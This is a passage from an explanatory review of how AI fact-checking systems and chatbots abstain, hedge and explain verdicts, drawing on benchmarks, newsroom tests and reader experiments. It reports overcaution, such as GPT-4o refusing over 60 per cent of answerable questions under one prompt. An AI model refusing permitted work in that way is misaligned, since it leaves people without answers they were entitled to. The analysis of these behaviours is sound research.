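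The rate in a working system would probably be higher than 7 to 14 per cent, because most of the leftover passages were plainly about something else, while a search engine tends to return passages that are almost relevant. Pavlíček and colleagues' system reached a verdict far more often when it searched all of Wikipedia.

Competition results suggest that this problem is general. Ullrich and Drchal's system won the second AVeriTeC shared task in 2025, but *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports that no system in the contest scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and conflicting evidence. Entrants had little incentive to work on insufficient evidence because that label is rare in AVeriTeC.

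The judges probably fail on the two classes for different reasons. Given the annotators' evidence, the 9B judge was right on 33 of the 45 claims with insufficient evidence, so a small model can often apply that label when the evidence has been selected for it. With the same help, it was right on only seven of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence, and the other three judges got two right in total, so better retrieval alone would not fix the errors on that class.

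### What tests of public chatbots measure

The public mostly checks claims with chatbots, which were not designed as verdict systems. Studies of chatbots use more realistic questions than the controlled tests do, but most count false answers and reveal little about abstention.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, chose either one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "Not Enough Information". The main score was macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six ratings.

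*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 without any evidence. Reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found anything useful. When the models were given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, scores rose by 233 per cent on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

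Each summary behind the last result ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to find the summary that matched the claim and copy the rating. That is useful when a fact-check already exists, but it doesn't show that the models could judge a new claim from good evidence. The low scores without evidence also need careful interpretation, because confusing "mostly true" with "half true" counts as an error.

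DeVerna and colleagues left the "Not Enough Information" label out of the main score because PolitiFact has no such rating, and they analysed its use separately. Abstaining presumably still lowered a model's score, because the claim didn't receive its correct rating. If so, a model that often abstained could score as low as one that often gave wrong ratings.

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing AI models on claims it was about to publish articles about. Its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim, and found 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and Grok misidentified an old video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv under missile attack. Some models that had been wrong answered correctly once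 Full Fact's article was online.

The timing makes this a good test of how the models handle breaking news, when the right response is often that the facts aren't established yet. But a count of major errors doesn't show the error rate or how often the models gave that response. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI objected that the reporters had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Both objections limit what the trial can show about the products most people use.

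*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's separate benchmark, comes closer to measuring caution. Full Fact staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers on five criteria, one of which covers whether an answer conveys uncertainty and states its limits. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. The chatbots should usually have qualified those answers rather than withheld them, so the benchmark measures missing caveats more than missing abstentions.

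In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported a better result. NPR, the American broadcaster, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories.

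All 30 stories were false, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would get full marks. The test therefore can't detect whether a chatbot wrongly refutes true claims or abstains on them too often. The search engines withheld AI summaries, Bing for more than half of the questions and Google for three. The companies give little detail about when a summary appears, so outsiders can't tell whether thin evidence was the reason.

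NewsGuard's 2025 report found that chatbots were declining to answer less often than before and giving false answers more often. The first change may partly explain the second. Suppose a chatbot declines 30 questions in 100, answers 50 correctly and gets 20 wrong. If it later answers all 100 and the same share of its answers are wrong, it will get about 29 wrong.

| Study | Abstention | Errors |
|---|---|---|
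| DeVerna and colleagues | Reported apart from the main score | Yes, on six ratings |
| Full Fact, trial | No | Major errors, as a count |
| Full Fact, benchmark | Partly, as stated uncertainty | Yes |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | No | Yes, on false stories only |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Yes, as non-response | Yes |

### Why the studies disagree

Instructions can matter more than the model. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen3 detected unanswerable questions with F1 scores above 0.88 when told to reply "No answer" if the text lacked one. They didn't have to name a defect, as models did in *RefusalBench*, where the results look far worse.

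The mix of questions also inflates the F1 score. In one set-up, Llama-3.1 had an F1 score of 0.896 and an accuracy of 0.832. If the F1 score is for a single class, at least 72 per cent of the questions belonged to that class, and a program that always chose it would have an F1 score of at least 0.84.

Instructions can also make models abstain too often. *RefusalBench* tells models to rely only on the supplied text. When Thakur and colleagues used its prompt on their *Minecraft* questions, models declined many that they could have answered. The prompt may therefore partly explain why GPT-4o refused over 60 per cent of the answerable questions in *RefusalBench*, as may the small flaws that its researchers had planted in each one.

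**Studies of the same general claim** may also make different comparisons. "Reasoning harms abstention" is a fair summary of what Kirichenko and colleagues found when they compared reasoning models with the models they came from. Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of extra thinking, which changed its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Thakur and colleagues switched thinking on and off in 13 models. Without a search, thinking significantly reduced abstention in eight models and increased it in none, but with retrieved passages the effect varied from model to model. These results are compatible, because training with a reward for correct answers may reduce abstention even if a longer chain of thought, by itself, does little once the model has evidence to read.

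**The model that grades the replies** can determine the result of a comparison. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, tests models on multi-part questions when the supplied material covers only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask an admissions assistant about a degree, a language test and a grade average. Two of the tested models differed when one model graded the replies but not when another did.

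Partly covered questions are also hard to score as a choice between answering and abstaining. Once the pilot's models were instructed to stay within the material, they mostly stopped filling in the missing parts. Their main remaining error was adding an unsupported detail to a part that the material did cover. A verdict system's single label for a whole claim would not reveal this error, because the label could be right while the explanation contained a statement that no source supports.

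## How readers respond to explanations and unsure answers

A false detail in an explanation does harm only if readers believe it, and a justified abstention helps only if they understand it. The three main experiments on these questions used models from 2023, which were much weaker than current ones, so their figures for model accuracy are out of date. People's reading habits have probably changed less.

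### Fact-checks that did not help

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested whether ChatGPT's fact-checks help people tell true news from false. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines, half of them true. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some always saw ChatGPT's fact-check, some could click to reveal it, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

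The researchers used GPT-3.5 and asked it once about each headline, in January 2023:

| | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Discernment is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks than among people who saw none, but the difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9). Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT could hardly have matched that, because it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines.

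The comparison therefore doesn't show that readers prefer human fact-checkers to AI. The human texts opened with a clear, correct verdict on every headline and added a comment on the publisher's reliability. The researchers also recruited the group that read the human texts a year later than the group that read the AI texts. A model that confirmed most of the true headlines might have done much better.

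ChatGPT's mistakes affected readers. When it labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it gave an unsure answer about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share by 9.8. But the unsure result comes from two headlines. Belief barely changed for the 13 true headlines that received unsure answers. If readers generally took doubt as a sign of truth, belief should have risen there too. The wording may have played a part, since ChatGPT's unsure answers often included the phrase "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild encouragement.

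### Explanations against passages

In Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check against Wikipedia. Each worker saw one of five kinds of help, so there were only 16 people per group. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the explanations from ten retrieved passages and gave the right verdict on 78 per cent of claims.

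The table shows the percentage of correct judgements separately for claims where the model's ordinary explanation was right and claims where it was wrong.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61 | 49 |
| Ten passages | 79 | 54 |
| The explanation | 87 | 35 |
| An argument for each side | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. They often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Those who noticed the error mostly did so because the explanation contradicted itself.

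Passages were safer, but readers took 2.5 minutes per claim with them and one minute with explanations, and overall accuracy was almost the same (73 per cent with passages and 74 per cent with explanations). Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. On these figures, readers do better with explanations if the model is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. With a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would score about 84 per cent with explanations and 78 per cent with passages. That assumes they would catch its errors as often as they caught GPT-3.5's, which may be optimistic, because a better model's errors could be more plausible. Passages are still the better choice when a single wrong verdict would do serious harm.

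A later experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), partly confirms this pattern. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or inconsistent explanations.

In one case from Si and colleagues' experiment, the explanation resembled an insufficient-information verdict. The claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, and the explanation listed nine tours and concluded that the evidence did not establish eleven. One participant, who had also seen the passages, found only a couple of tours in them and still judged the claim true. Participants could answer only true or false, so anyone who accepted that the evidence was insufficient still had to guess. Such guesses made up 28.6 per cent of the errors among people who had both the passages and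 a correct explanation.

### Different ways to express doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how 404 Americans responded to different wordings of doubt. The participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, four right and four wrong. For two of the groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" of half the answers with a hedge.

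| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Wish to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but it seems…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear, but it seems…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and improved their accuracy, but also made them less willing to use it. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, which could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, which is unsurprising because half of its answers were wrong.

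Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. An impersonal hedge raised readers' accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent when the system was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent when the system was right. At those rates, an impersonal hedge improves readers' accuracy on average only if the answer is more than about 43 per cent likely to be wrong. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 30 per cent. Both thresholds are rough because this part of the analysis was exploratory and the margins of error are wide.

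The wording also changed what people blamed for the uncertainty. With impersonal hedges, 51.5 per cent blamed conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, and 7.4 per cent blamed the system's own limitations. With first-person hedges, the figures were 41.3 and 20.7 per cent. A verdict system could therefore write "the sources do not settle this" when evidence is lacking and "this system could not interpret the figures" when the judge is at fault.

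Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 per cent for "I am sure it's". Agreement rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment are much higher, even for hedged answers, partly because they include people who reached the same answer independently.

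Both studies tested answers that began with a hedge. A verdict system that abstains gives readers no answer to agree with, so these results are only indirect evidence of how readers respond to an abstention.

### What fact-checkers want to know

Professionals have different needs from casual readers. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents in mid-2024 and asked each how they had checked a recent claim. The fact-checkers wanted explanations they could replicate, which would trace the model's reasoning, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and gaps in the information.

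Ten interviews are too few to show how common these wishes are, but a confidence score of 0.6 meets none of them. The wish to see the model's reasoning is the hardest to satisfy, because the written reasoning may not be what produced the verdict. References and gaps are easier for someone else to check. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists, so good results with crowdworkers may not carry over to newsrooms.

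### CLUE: naming the passages that disagree

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, present CLUE, a method that explains a judge's uncertainty by pointing to agreement and conflict in the evidence. It needs access to the judge's internal numbers and works in four steps:

1. The program calculates the entropy of the judge's probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral", which is higher when they are more evenly spread.
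2. It compares the claim with each passage and the passages with each other. For each pair of texts, it reads the judge's attention scores, which show how strongly the model links each word to the others. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked words, and neighbouring words in a group become a phrase.
3. A second model, GPT-4o in the main tests, labels each pair of linked phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
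4. The judge receives the three highest-scoring pairs and writes a verdict and an explanation of how they affect its confidence.

For the bus claim, CLUE might link "20 per cent" in the operator's press release with "8 per cent" in the council's count and label them as disagreeing. The explanation could then give those two figures as the reason for the doubt. A second version of CLUE also reduces the judge's attention to all other words while it writes the explanation.

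CLUE explains doubt about which label to choose, not a lack of evidence. A judge that divides its probability 45, 45 and 10 per cent between the three labels has an entropy of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.10. A judge that gives "neutral" 95 per cent has an entropy of only 0.23, even though "neutral" means that the evidence doesn't settle the claim. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers conflicting evidence but not missing evidence. They tested it with two or three passages per claim.

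To test whether the explanations reflect the judge's actual uncertainty, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input. A faithful explanation should more often mention the insertions that changed the uncertainty most. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between an insertion's effect on uncertainty and its mention in the explanation was negative for all three models on both datasets, between −0.03 and −0.13. With the second version of CLUE it was positive but still weak, between 0.02 and 0.10. The explanations also mentioned at most 44 per cent of the phrase pairs the program had supplied.

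Twelve people ranked explanations for 40 claims, three per claim. They ranked a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73 per cent of the time and for overall quality 68 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues describe this as about twice the rate for ordinary prompting. However, two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random ranking would put one of them first about 67 per cent of the time, almost exactly the result for overall quality. The researchers also report that each version of CLUE ranked above ordinary prompting in the full rankings, but agreement among the raters was moderate to low.

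Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people found explanations of uncertainty more helpful than a verdict with a number. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't measure whether readers judge claims better. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the people misled by wrong explanations also found those explanations convincing.

### An informative answer about the bus lanes

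A bare "insufficient information" on the claim "The new bus lanes cut journey times by 20 per cent" doesn't tell readers why the system abstained. It also hides the council's count, the most useful thing the system found. A fuller answer could look like this, with invented details:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Not enough information. The claim does not specify which routes it covers, and no source shows that the lanes caused the change. |
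| What was searched | The council's website, the bus operator's website and two local news sites, on 5 October 2026. |
| What the sources establish | The council's count shows journeys 8 per cent shorter across all routes. The operator reports a cut of 20 per cent on one route. A news item repeats the operator's figure and adds no evidence. |
| What is missing or in conflict | The two figures cover different routes, so both could be right. Neither source compares roads with and without new lanes. |
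| Narrower claim supported | Average journey times across all routes fell, by 8 per cent on the council's count. |
| What would settle it | The speaker's explanation of which routes were meant, and timings from before and after the lanes opened, on those routes and on similar roads without lanes. If the speaker meant all routes, the council's count would refute the claim. |

The program should copy the search details from its own log instead of relying on the model to reproduce them. It should also link each figure to the sentence that contains it. The last row needs the most care because a model can easily make up a document that would settle the matter. It is safer to describe the kind of measurement needed than to name a specific report.

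This answer meets several of the fact-checkers' requests, since they could repeat the search, open the council's count and ask the speaker about the routes. It also gives a resident who reads only the verdict a reason for the doubt, which the label alone would not. It is reasonable to expect an answer like this to work better than a bare abstention, but none of the reader experiments above compared the two.

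### How well the objections hold up

**Readers may ignore detailed caveats.** In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, people who could choose to reveal fact-checks opened slightly more than half of them on average, but nearly half of these participants opened an average of only 7.5 out of 40. Many readers will therefore miss caveats placed behind a button. Even visible hedges have limited effect. When the AI system in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave a wrong answer with a hedge, only about half of readers' final answers were correct, compared with 65 per cent for people without AI answers.

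These studies did not vary the length of a caveat, so they can't show how much detail is too much. Their participants may also be more careful than the public. DeVerna and colleagues told people in advance to answer "yes" to a made-up headline about a yellow sky, and excluded those who did not. In the groups with a recorded figure, 50 to 67 per cent failed this check. Developers should put the reason for abstaining in the first sentence and assume that many readers will see nothing else.

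**Readers may take an unsure answer as a hint.** The evidence is mixed. DeVerna and colleagues found increased belief in two false headlines, but they cite a 2021 study by Park and colleagues suggesting that readers can take an uncertain fact-check to mean "false". Both effects could be real and depend on the wording or the claim. It seems sensible to avoid phrases such as "this is possible" and "there is no evidence for this", because each leans towards a verdict. The bus answer instead reports what the sources measured.

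**Frequent abstention may send people to worse sources.** In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges led people to search elsewhere more often, but the researchers did not measure the quality of the sources they found. People did their own web search for 34 per cent of answers with a first-person hedge and 23 per cent of the same system's unhedged answers. First-person hedges also made people want to use the system less, although impersonal ones did not. People without the AI relied on their own searches for 93 per cent of questions and were the most accurate group. That advantage may not hold for a political rumour, where a search can return the rumour itself, or when the alternative is a system that is rarely wrong. An abstention that links to the council's count gives readers a better starting point than searching from scratch.

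**Readers may trust references without checking them.** Across the three groups that saw AI answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked at least one link for 31 to 35 per cent of questions, but reported reading the linked sources for 64 to 72 per cent. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

It is less clear whether unchecked references do harm on balance. In the 2025 experiment with 308 people, sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers. But in Si and colleagues' experiment, adding passages and citations to a wrong explanation raised accuracy only from 35 to 43 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw passages alone scored 54 per cent. A verdict system can make checking easier by printing the decisive sentence beside the verdict, so that a reader sees the words "one route" from the operator's press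 release without opening a link.
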